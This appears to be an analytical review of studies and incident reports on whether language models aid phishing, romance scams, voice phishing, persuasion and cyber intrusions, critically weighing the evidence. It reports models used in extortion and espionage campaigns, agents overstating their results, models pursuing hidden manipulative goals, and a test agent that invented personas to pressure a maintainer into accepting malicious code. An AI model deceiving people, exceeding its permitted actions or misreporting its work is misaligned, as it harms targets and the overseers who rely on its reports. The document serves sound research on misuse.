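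The human researcher did much better than the models. Of the 99 people who received the researcher's messages, 24 clicked (24.2%, with a margin of error of about 8 points). Experts and models had performed about equally in 2024, but those experts wrote one message for the whole group, while the researcher in Braunschweig studied each target. The Braunschweig models were also far weaker than the best available, with at most 14 billion parameters. Czybik and colleagues found in a small trial that ChatGPT compiled better profiles, and they regard their result as a lower bound. None of these experiments used a model released in 2026, so they are poor evidence of how today's best models would compare with a person who studies each target.

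*Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues), a survey published in September 2026, looks more closely at which details matter. The researchers asked 180 working Americans for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight messages for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest used everything. The participants had consented and knew that the messages were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each message was and chose what they would do with it.

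At the lowest level, people chose to open the link 31.9% of the time. The figure was about 36% at the two middle levels, which is not clearly different from the lowest, and 43.0% at the highest. Among the answers where people would not open the link, the share who would report the message fell from 37% to 28%, while the share who would simply delete it rose from 14% to 20%. An employer might care about the drop in reports as much as about the clicks, since a report lets the security team warn everybody else.

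The participants' explanations suggest that more detail sometimes fails because it doesn't fit the recipient's work. Of 329 comments about how a message related to the person's work, a third were negative. One participant stopped trusting a message that mentioned lesson plans, because the job didn't involve any. An attacker would make such errors more often than GPT-4o did here, because the participants had supplied the facts themselves.

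These results record what people said they would do, and probably overstate what they would actually do. More than a third of all answers were to open the link, even though everyone knew the messages were phishing. The same caution applies to *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026), in which models wrote messages based on the public posts of 200 Instagram users. People in the user study found such messages less suspicious than real phishing emails, but nobody sent any to the Instagram users. The paper also cites an older experiment in which knowledge of a person's social network raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%.

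| Comparison | Less personal | More personal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older experiment cited by Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues | 16% | 72% | 4.5 |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2024 experiment | 12% | 54% | 4.5 |
| Czybik and colleagues, people with public information only | 5.9% | 10.4% | 1.8 |
| Francia and colleagues, stated choices | 31.9% | 43.0% | 1.3 |

The effect has the same direction in all four comparisons, but its size varies widely. Among the three recent ones, the effect is smaller when the comparison better isolates personal detail. The survey varied little else and gives the smallest ratio. Even the Braunschweig figure partly reflects subject matter, since the personal messages covered different topics from the general ones. For model-written messages to university staff, the best estimate so far seems to be less than a doubling, though it could be higher with better models.

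### From a test to a real attack

A ratio such as 4.5 depends as much on the control message as on the message being tested. The 2024 control began as real spam, but mail programs sometimes blocked it, so the researchers toned it down until every program accepted it. This made it more presentable than much real spam, but it was still a weak comparison. The 54% for full automation would have been two to three times as high as the 19 to 28% for the 2023 Starbucks control.

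The same problem affects the Braunschweig study to a lesser degree. Its human-written general message closely resembled ones the university had used in earlier training, so staff may have recognised the type. Two such exercises in 2024 had rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with 4.1% in this study. The Reuters test had no control message, so an ordinary scam email might have done better or worse than 11% with the same people.

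The way a study recruits people can raise or lower its click rates. The 2024 volunteers had told the researchers their university and field of work, which made it easy for the software to find the right person. They were also expecting targeted emails, so a message about their own research would hardly have surprised them. Heiding and Lermen suspect that their older volunteers clicked less because they knew they were in a study on emails and received several within a few days. Czybik and colleagues also think that warning people in advance lowered their rates, and they cite an experiment in which people who got no warning clicked more.

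This probably accounts for much of the gap between 54% in one study of individually written messages and 10% in another. But high rates also occur outside studies of volunteers. Czybik and colleagues describe a trial in which Weinz and colleagues sent model-written messages to employees of three organisations and click rates exceeded 30%, particularly in smaller companies.

How well phishing works may depend heavily on spam filters. Both of the large university studies exempted their test messages from filtering, so their click rates don't account for the messages that filters would block in a real attack. At the university that Bethany and colleagues studied, filters caught 18,693 phishing attempts in 60 days, while 934, or roughly one in twenty, got through and caused an incident. But when Czybik and colleagues tested their messages against their university's commercial filter, it flagged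 only 1 of 3,949. Well-written phishing is hard to filter because it looks much like ordinary mail, though the researchers note that the repeated sender names would have exposed the campaign once somebody noticed them.

Suppose an attacker sends 1,000 personalised messages, and 10.4% of the people who receive them click the link. Earlier research on real campaigns, which Bethany and colleagues cite, found that at least 7.4% of visitors to phishing pages gave up their login details and later suffered fraudulent transactions. If the filter misses nearly all the messages, about 104 people click and 8 become victims. If it stops 95% of them, about 5 people click, and the attacker would need two or three such campaigns to expect one victim. These rates come from different sources and may not combine exactly, but the filter's twentyfold effect is far larger than any difference these experiments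 have found between a model and a human writer.

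## Can a model win trust over a long conversation or a phone call?

The sender of a phishing email gets one attempt to persuade the reader. In romance baiting, the scammer has weeks and can drop a story that isn't working. A phone scammer has less time but can hear each doubt and answer it immediately. Romance baiting and phone scams have always needed a person for every conversation, so a capable model could save criminals a lot of work. However, there is little evidence of how well one would do.

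### Who does the talking

For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims of romance baiting and 145 people who had worked in these scams, mainly in compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these insiders, 115 had done low-level work, and most of them were trafficking survivors. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

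The fraud has three stages. Low-level workers first contact strangers in bulk and find out their age, job, family background and investment experience. They drop the unpromising ones and chat with the others every day for weeks or months, following a playbook. Once a victim trusts the persona, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior specialist, who gets the victim onto a fake trading platform and takes the money.

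In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% worked on the first two stages. The paper's abstract presents this as the share of scam labour in general, but data from one division can't support that claim. The evidence for the handover to specialists is stronger, because it came up in all 145 accounts.

Gressel and colleagues added questions about AI to their interviews in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed after that reported daily use of ChatGPT, mainly to translate, polish drafts and suggest replies for the worker to paste into the chat. None described a model handling the whole trust-building stage alone. Insiders said cost was the main obstacle, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than a model.

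To replace most of these workers, a model would only need to get a stranger to trust a persona enough for a specialist to step in and take the money.

### Seven days with two strangers

Gressel and colleagues tested whether a model could win trust over a long conversation. They recruited 36 volunteers through a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot and ten others dropped out, leaving 22 people from 12 countries. The volunteers believed the study was about how people form relationships online. They agreed to text two people on WhatsApp for seven days, for at least 15 minutes a day with each.

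One of the two partners was an agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The human partners came from the same university and had six hours of training in tactics taken from scammers' playbooks. Both kinds of partner had similar invented backgrounds, followed a seven-day plan for building trust and kept the conversation friendly rather than romantic. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers revealed it at the end.

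Participants then filled in three standard questionnaires about their trust in each partner. The model's average score was higher (p = 0.007). If people trusted both partners equally, a gap this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand. The difference was clearest in emotional trust and felt connection. The model also scored higher on reliability and on a scale for trust in online communication, but those gaps could be due to chance.

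Attention may explain much of the model's advantage. Participants sent 70 to 80% of their messages to the model rather than the human. They described it as a good listener, and one called its company "almost addictive". The model was compared with briefly trained beginners, who were chatting as part of their regular jobs, without the months of practice a real scammer has or the pressure forced labourers face. Gressel and colleagues accept that real operators would probably do better. But a real operator may be handling dozens of chats at once, with little attention to spare for each.

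Some participants suspected that the model wasn't human, but nearly all of them explained away their suspicions, even after it forgot a name or introduced itself twice. After the researchers revealed that one partner was a model, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight. The result also suggests that people could tell the partners apart once they had a reason to try.

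### Ten installs against four

On the seventh day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. The paper reports that 46% did so for the model and 18% for the human. With 22 participants, this must mean about 10 people and 4 people, though 10 of 22 rounds to 45%.

Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it is depends on how many people installed both apps. Only people who installed one app and refused the other provide evidence of a difference. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the model's, then six people installed only the model's, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time. If nobody installed both, the split is 10 to 4, and the figure rises to about 18%. If even one person installed only the human's app, the figure would exceed the conventional limit of 5%.

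The two requests also differed. The model recommended a productivity app and the human recommended a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, and some participants may have had more use for the productivity app.

Installing a free app also takes only a minute, and the person can delete it afterwards. It resembles the step in the real fraud where the victim joins a fake investment platform, but the victim then has to pay money in. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that the 46% does not predict financial loss. Even after a week of chatting with a partner they liked and trusted, 12 of the 22 participants didn't install the app.

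The trust scores are the more useful result because the low-level worker in a real operation doesn't collect the money. The scores show that a model could maintain a friendly relationship for a week, at least with people who had agreed to keep talking. A questionnaire cannot show whether people would still trust the persona after it asked for money or after a specialist took it over.

### Automated phone calls

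The best-documented experiment on automated voice phishing is reported in *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024). The researchers built a system that could hold a phone conversation without human help. It turned the other person's speech into text, had GPT-4 Turbo write an answer and read the answer out in a synthetic voice.

The researchers hired 240 people online to play the secretary of an invented company. Each received public and confidential information about the company and took three calls. Two callers had harmless purposes. The other tried to get the chief executive's direct phone number, the secretary's password or the secretary's social security number, all fictitious. The participants did not know that the callers were automated or that one was malicious.

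Figueiredo and colleagues divided 240 participants into four groups of 60 and gave each group a stronger warning than the last. In total, 124 participants (52%) disclosed the confidential item.

| What the researchers told the group | Disclosed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% |
| Secretaries should not give confidential information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% |
| The same, with examples of such information | 23 of 60 | 38% |
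| Be careful, because the company has already suffered such attacks by phone | 20 of 60 | 33% |

Of the 80 people, 49 gave away the phone number, the item people gave most often, and 35 gave away the password.

These rates probably overstate what the same system would have achieved against real employees. The participants were playing a role that involved helping callers, and the secrets they guarded were fictional. The fall from 77% to 33% is encouraging, although people in a role-play may follow a warning more closely than staff who heard it in training months earlier. The experiment also had no human callers for comparison, so it doesn't measure uplift.

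The system had faults that newer ones may not share. For example, it tended to interrupt people who were spelling out a password, and these calls were less likely to succeed. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a more recent study of how people perceive synthetic voices in voice phishing, argues that earlier work mainly measured the success and cost of automated calls and neglected whether the voices seemed authentic. That is a little unfair to Figueiredo and colleagues, who did ask their participants about this after revealing that the callers were automated, and found that 68% had thought the conversations realistic. But both the 52% and the 68% are weak evidence about voice agents built on the models of 2026.

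### Changing opinions

Much larger experiments have tested how well models persuade people, mostly about politics. Three come from overlapping teams that include researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

The largest experiment is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). In it, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rated their agreement with a position before and after. The experiment measured only beliefs and did not require participants to act on them.

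Talking with a model shifted opinions 41 to 52% more than reading a 200-word message written by a model, and 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. The most effective instruction told the model to supply facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. The changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

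Giving the model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average. Personal detail raised the click rate by a factor of 1.8 in the university experiment by Czybik and colleagues, but phishing messages, unlike arguments about tax policy, have to look as if they belong in the recipient's inbox.

The team also showed that a fraudster might not need a leading company's model. Extra training for persuasiveness raised a small open-weight model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with GPT-4o at the time.

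Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared models with skilled people. They included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The models still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of the 275 people who argued against the models in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above the models' average.

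The advantage came largely from the amount of text the models produced. A model's reply averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited a model's replies to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had received further coaching.

This matters for romance baiting, because an agent posing as a person has to text like one. The agent in the WhatsApp experiment wrote short messages with delays between them, so it lacked the advantage that let models beat champion debaters. The restricted model was still as good as coached experts, and most of the people it would replace in a scam compound are not experts.

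### From opinion to action

A fraudster needs people to act on a changed opinion. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 British adults in total, that measured both opinions and actions. Participants chatted with a model that either tried to persuade them to support a real petition or discussed something neutral. The researchers then recorded who signed the petition with their name and email address. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher in the persuasion group in the first experiment and 19.7 points higher in the second.

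The versions of the model that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that experiments on opinions may be a poor guide to behaviour. The correlations alone are weak evidence for this, because with so few versions and strategies, even a true correlation of 0.5 could easily produce such results. The ranking of strategies is stronger evidence, since supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the worst of the eight at getting people to sign.

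Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported it.

In the final experiment of the study with debaters, eighteen professional fundraisers and Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade participants to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model raised it by 21.3 pence. The experiment measured behaviour with real money, but the sum was small, participants had only just earned it, and it went to a well-known charity. About four and a half months later, neither the model nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This would matter little to a fraudster who takes the money during the conversation or who, as in romance baiting, is in touch with the victim every day.

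Researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, come closest to testing persuasion as a fraudster would use it. For *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Gemini 3 Pro had a hidden goal, such as steering the participant towards a riskier investment fund, a particular policy or one of two food supplements. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Afterwards, participants could commit money from their bonus by investing it in the strategy they had chosen, donating it to a campaign or giving it up for a trial of the supplement. The bonus for investing was about a dollar. (The funds, campaigns and supplements were all invented, as participants learned at the end.)

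The table compares the cards with the version of the model instructed to manipulate. The first two columns of figures cover only people who initially held the opposing view.

| Topic | Changed sides: cards | Changed sides: model | Committed money: cards | Committed money: model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 35% | 65% | 52% | 62% |
| Public policy | 31% | 49% | 12% | 15% |
| Health | 46% | 55% | 10% | 11% |

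The model changed more minds than the cards on all three topics. Finance was the only topic where it also got significantly more people to commit money, and its lead there was 30 points in belief and 10 points in behaviour. This is concerning because finance is the topic closest to romance baiting. But the cards are a weak comparison, and a human fraudster might have done as well or better.

A second version of the model had the same hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and it was told not to deceive. In the policy experiments, 8.8% of its replies contained manipulative techniques such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% for the first version. Yet in nine of twelve comparisons across the three topics, the two versions' results did not differ significantly. An operator may therefore get similar results without asking the model to manipulate.

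### Persuasion tests in system cards

Some developers now test for manipulation before they release a model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than a baseline without generative AI, but showed no significant gain over earlier models and stayed below the company's alert threshold. Google DeepMind (2026) describes evaluations like those of Akbulut and colleagues as the foundation for these tests.

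The line in the report combines belief and behaviour under the term "manipulative efficacy", so a reader of that line alone can't tell that the model was much better at changing people's beliefs than at changing what they did with their money. "No significant gain over earlier models" compares models only with each other and doesn't show how any of them would compare with a practised human fraudster. The model tested is now a year old, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists several newer ones, including Gemini 4 Argon from October 2026.

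Other developers also assess harmful manipulation, including xAI, whose *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers it alongside cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a test helps assess fraud risk only if it records what people did as well as what they thought.

### The people whom averages hide

All these figures are averages over volunteers, whereas fraudsters select their targets. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed said that workers constantly screened targets. Workers looked for people with money who seemed lonely, eager for contact and not very sceptical, and dropped those who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts.

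Suppose a share *s* of the population is highly susceptible and pays at a rate *a*, while everyone else pays at a rate *b*. The average rate is then

*r* = *s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*.

In an invented example, 1% of people are susceptible to a scam, 30% of those people would pay, and nobody else would, so the average success rate is 0.3%. Researchers who tested the scam on 1,000 random people would find about three victims and might conclude that it hardly works. A group of 22 would have an 80% chance of containing no susceptible person at all. But an operation that screened perfectly for susceptible people would succeed with 30% of those it spent time on. If a model doubled that rate, the experiment with 1,000 people would find about six victims instead of three, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. This problem affects every study in this section.

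The studies provide little evidence about who is susceptible. Figueiredo and colleagues found no significant link between disclosure and age, gender, education or profession, and inferred that people of all kinds are vulnerable. But their participants were guarding an invented password, so loneliness and savings had no bearing on the task. Gressel and colleagues argue that their volunteers were probably more digitally literate than typical victims, so the danger to others may be greater. That is plausible, although the traits the insiders described were mainly money and loneliness, which plenty of digitally literate people have. Akbulut and colleagues leave romance and vulnerable groups to future research, but they did find that participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

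How participants are selected can also make laboratory results look too alarming. The WhatsApp volunteers had agreed to talk for 15 minutes a day, whereas many of the strangers a scammer contacts soon stop replying. The experiment therefore probably overstates the success rate per person contacted, even if it understates the rate per person chosen.

In the petition experiments, the conversations moved people to act mainly when they were already sympathetic, which suggests why screening works so well for fraudsters. Someone who already longs for company or a better return on their savings doesn't need to be persuaded to want it, so a patient and attentive model may be more useful to a scammer than one that argues very well.

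Hazell's point about the cost of spear phishing also applies to this screening. Operations drop people who are doubtful or less wealthy because building trust takes so much of a worker's time. Models that cost less than workers could let operations keep talking to these people.

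## How much of a real cyberattack have models carried out, and where were people deceived?

The experiments on phishing and conversation end when somebody clicks a link, gives away a password or installs an app. In an attack on an organisation, most of the work comes after that point, and some attackers get in without deceiving anyone. The most detailed public accounts of what models have done in such attacks come from Anthropic, which can see how attackers use its model Claude and its programming agent, Claude Code.

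### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, finding out which systems an organisation runs and who works there. They prepare tools, such as malicious software. Next they need initial access, a first way into the network. One employee's account rarely gives access to the most valuable data, so attackers try to gain more rights (privilege escalation) and move from one machine to others (lateral movement). They then copy data out and sell it, study it or threaten to publish it.

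An attacker can get initial access by deceiving a person, exploiting a flaw in internet-facing software, or buying a stolen password. Deception can help again inside the network. In lateral phishing, which Bethany and colleagues imitated, messages come from a coworker's real account. In extortion, persuasion comes at the end, when the attacker presses the victim to pay.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), the security company's report on attacks it has seen, cites figures from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, on how attackers first got in. Voice phishing was the second most common method, at 11%, while email phishing had fallen to 6%. These figures may understate the role of deception, because an attacker who logs in with a stolen password may have bought it from someone who phished it months earlier. Research seems to have concentrated on the wrong channel, since most experiments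 with model-written deception have tested email rather than phone calls.

### What 832 banned accounts did with Claude

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched a summary of what each user had done to ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods, sorted by purpose. They counted 13,873 actions, covering 482 methods and all 14 purposes in the catalogue. The median account used Claude for 16 methods.

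Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69%) used Claude to prepare for attacks by developing capabilities, and nearly all of those worked on malicious software. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others on the network. 80% of the accounts used Claude Code, which is an agent, so lack of an agent doesn't explain the difference.

The 6.5% refers to accounts, not intrusions. Some users may have had Claude write a program and then moved through a network by hand, and others may never have attacked anyone. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of a typical attack a model performs.

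Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts that Guru and colleagues rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Searching for user accounts inside a system became 8.9% more common, while phishing fell by 8.6%. They interpret these changes as a gradual move from preparing attacks to working inside victims' networks.

The fall in phishing is only weak evidence that attackers are losing interest in deception. It is unclear whether the 8.6% is a relative fall or a fall in percentage points. If it is relative, for example from 100 observations to about 91, it could easily be chance. Attackers can also write phishing messages with almost any model, including an open-weight one on their own computer, so they have little reason to risk losing a Claude account. Spear phishing was about as common among the highest-risk accounts as among the lowest-risk ones, as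 one would expect given that nearly anyone can now do it.

### What selection and scoring do to these figures

These 832 accounts are only some of those Anthropic banned for cyber misuse. Guru and colleagues chose the ones with enough detail to match against the catalogue. This favours long technical projects, because someone who asked for two convincing emails and then left would provide very little to match. The sample also covers only breaches of Anthropic's rules on cyber activity, so it probably misses most fraud against consumers. It excludes anyone Anthropic failed to detect, and careful attackers may be overrepresented in that group.

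Guru and colleagues conclude that more attackers are using AI, but their sample can't establish that because it was selected for its detail. The rise in risk is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic changed its detection during the year. It began developing a misuse classifier for extortion activity after the case it disclosed in August 2025, and improved its cyber classifiers after the espionage case it disclosed in November. Both changes would help it catch more people working inside victims' networks, even if their number hadn't grown. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. They also point to more users asking for help inside networks, but better detection could have produced that increase too.

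The risk score has its own problems. Traditional formulas multiply the factors:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact.

When risk is calculated by multiplying factors, it is zero if any factor is zero. Guru and colleagues instead add up points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the observed or possible impact, giving a total between 0 and 100. They wanted a user who builds working malicious software to score high even if nobody has found a victim, which makes sense for deciding whom to investigate. But suppose the three parts had equal weight. A user who scored 80%, 90% and 0% on them would get 57 points, well above the study's average of 46.8, without having harmed anyone. Guru and colleagues state that the score does not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise to 56% does not mean that more attacks succeeded.

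The score also draws partly on Anthropic's automated classifiers, along with evidence from investigators and public sources. Unless Anthropic rescored every account with the same version of the classifiers, a change in them could alter both which accounts Anthropic caught and how risky they appeared. If the scores followed a bell curve, an average rise of only about 0.6 standard deviations would be enough to lift the share of accounts above the medium-risk line from 33% to 56%.

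Guru and colleagues found that lateral movement was the best marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average risk score of 56.4. The scoring method partly explains this, since a user who is moving through a network normally has a victim, and the model is helping with the attack itself. They checked for one form of circularity by removing technical skill from the score. Skill correlated only weakly with the remaining score (r = 0.28), which means the users who got the most dangerous help were often not the most skilled.

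I would therefore put more weight on the individual cases than on the trend.

### Three intrusions

In three unusual cases that Anthropic has described at length, models did far more than prepare the attack.

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code against at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude searched for exposed remote-access systems, helped during break-ins and sorted the stolen data. The criminal set the goal and supplied preferred methods, but Claude helped decide how to get in and which data to take. It also analysed each victim's finances to work out how much to demand.

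The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000, although the report elsewhere mentions some above $500,000. Claude wrote a separate demand for each victim, using the victim's financial figures and its industry's regulations. There is no sign that the criminal had to deceive anyone at these organisations to get in. Persuasion mattered only when the criminal demanded payment, and even then most of the pressure came from the stolen data. Anthropic does not report how many victims paid, so we can't tell from this case whether a tailored demand works better than a standard one.

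The second case is a campaign against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group and confirms a handful of break-ins. The group built a scaffold in which several copies of Claude looked for weaknesses, exploited them, tested stolen passwords and sorted data by intelligence value. Human operators chose the targets and had to approve the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data to take.

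Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Two examples in its report fit this estimate, with a person accounting for at most about 14% of the working time in each. Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes in the first example, compared with two to six hours and five to twenty minutes in the second.

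The share of time or requests that Claude handled doesn't measure how much it contributed to the attack's success. A ten-minute decision about which ministry to attack may matter more than four hours of scanning, and conventional scanning programs also run for hours unattended. The attack was new in that Claude chose many of the steps between one human decision and the next. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its results.

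Anthropic does not describe any employee being deceived in this campaign. The operators did lie to Claude about the purpose of the work, which Anthropic compares to social engineering. Deceiving the model matters for safeguards, but it is a different problem from deceiving a person at the target organization.

Deceiving people was central to the third case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a group whose activity is consistent with that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly government, military and diplomatic bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, as well as makers of drone components. Some of these organisations appeared only in the group's plans, so the figure is not a count of victims.

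AI workflows handled most of the group's phishing. They set up the websites and mail servers, sent the messages and watched for successful break-ins, while a person stepped in mainly to refine the instructions. The group got in mainly through phishing that abuses the genuine sign-in process for cloud email. The group stole mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. Claude also carried out parts of the intrusions under the group's direction. Across the cases in its report, Anthropic found that people still set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen.

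Even this group did not always rely on deception. It used stolen passwords to take more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. In another operation, it broke into at least three companies that run hotel WiFi, then showed guests deceptive prompts to install malicious software. Microsoft had described the same method in July, which gives this part of Anthropic's account some outside support.

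| | Extortion (August 2025) | Espionage (November 2025) | Russian-linked group (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | At least 17 affected | About 30 targeted, a handful breached | More than 20 targeted, mail stolen from at least 8 |
| What the model did | Helped break in, chose data, set and wrote demands | An estimated 80 to 90% of tactical work | Ran most of the phishing and parts of the intrusions |
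| What people decided | Goal and preferred methods | Targets and approval of major steps | Targets and changes to the workflows |
| Role of persuasion | Pressure to pay at the end | None reported against the targets' staff | Main way in |

None of the cases measures how much models improve persuasion. Anthropic doesn't report how many phishing messages the Russian-linked group sent or their click-through rate, and Russian espionage groups were phishing diplomats long before they had language models. The case does show that a model can take over the work beyond writing the message, which Hazell's cost estimate left out.

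The same September report describes criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. Most of their intrusions began with stolen passwords or access keys, but they also tricked employees by phone and email. Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude took part in the calls, but it is clearer about Claude's role after entry. In one case, agents did nearly all the work of collecting login tokens from more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours, after a break-in at a software provider they all used. Deceiving one employee at such a provider could therefore expose many organisations, even if their own staff made no mistakes.

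### What the British tests leave out

Company reports show what attackers managed to do with the models they had. Capability evaluations give a model a simulated network, called a cyber range, and record how far it gets. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step simulation by the AI Security Institute. On 1 December, the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a much better protected network, where the testers had not deliberately left a way through. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

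These ranges do not test whether a model can deceive people. Deception matters most in gaining initial access, and the earlier ranges began after that stage. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that Zero Energy had no real users and no internet access. A configuration error also gave the models more internal access at the start than the testers intended, no security team responded to the attack, and the developer's cyber safeguards were off. The results are strong evidence that a model can do the technical work once it has a foothold, but they do not show how it would get one in an organisation where the easiest way in is an employee.

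The AI Security Institute's evidence on deception came from an accident described in its *Incident Report*. The report covers 122 test runs in July 2026 in which agents had open internet access and a technical puzzle to solve. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented several personas and used them to press the maintainer of a real software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

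Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, so an operator might be able to cause deception just by setting a technical goal. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and in some runs a faulty task description made the puzzle seem impossible to solve in the intended way. The Institute is also unsure how far the agent understood that the people were real.

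The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and had resumed most evaluations by October with tighter internet controls (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). Those controls protect people outside the tests, but they also make future tests less likely to reveal deception by chance. To measure deception, testers would need to add simulated employees or people who had agreed to take part.

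### Faster attacks or new kinds of attack?

Google sees a different group of attackers through its model Gemini and Mandiant's investigations. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported in February that attackers had become more productive in reconnaissance, social engineering and writing malicious software. For example, the Iranian-linked group APT42 used Gemini to research targets and create personas, according to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*. Deception is more prominent in these reports than in Anthropic's account study, perhaps because many of the groups Google follows are spying operations that need access to particular people.

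In its May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that attackers still mostly used models as other people do, for research and solving technical problems. Some asked for charts of who worked in a company's finance, security or personnel department, which help attackers aim phishing at people with valuable access. Others had begun to use agents. Google also reported the first case in which it believed a criminal group had used AI to develop an exploit for a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. It based this belief on features of the code, and it may have stopped the attack before it began.

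That exploit bypassed a second login check but still required a valid password. It would therefore have complemented phishing rather than replaced it.

Sophos concludes that AI is speeding up familiar attacks more than it is creating new kinds. In its main example, discovered in May 2026, an attacker ran about a dozen agents inside a customer's network. The agents developed and tested malicious software in days instead of the weeks it would have taken by hand. The attacker later used ransomware and stole data. As in the Chinese campaign, the agents overstated their success, and Sophos's analysts could not fully confirm the results the agents recorded.

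Sophos could study this case because the attacker had left the development system on a device it could examine. Investigators usually see only the finished program or message and can't tell whether a model helped make it. Sophos therefore thinks attackers use AI more often than any security company can prove. This also limits its conclusion about new kinds of attack, since a new use of AI may leave the same traces as a known attack.

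Anthropic's account study is only weak support for Sophos's view. All 13,873 actions fitted the existing catalogue, but Guru and colleagues counted actions by matching them to that catalogue, so their method was poorly suited to finding anything outside it. They argue that the catalogue lacks entries for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next. The Chinese group organised familiar methods in an unfamiliar way, and it received the maximum risk score of 100 with only 30 methods, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts each used.

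Speed alone can also change the outcome. If an attacker needs time *a* to reach the data after getting in, and defenders need *d* to notice and *r* to respond, the attacker wins when

*a* < *d* + *r*.

If a company takes six hours to notice a stolen account and two more to close it, an attacker who needs three hours will succeed, but one who uses the same methods and needs two days will fail. In one of the ShinyHunters cases, the attacker took roughly three hours to go from a single stolen access token to full control of the victim's cloud systems.

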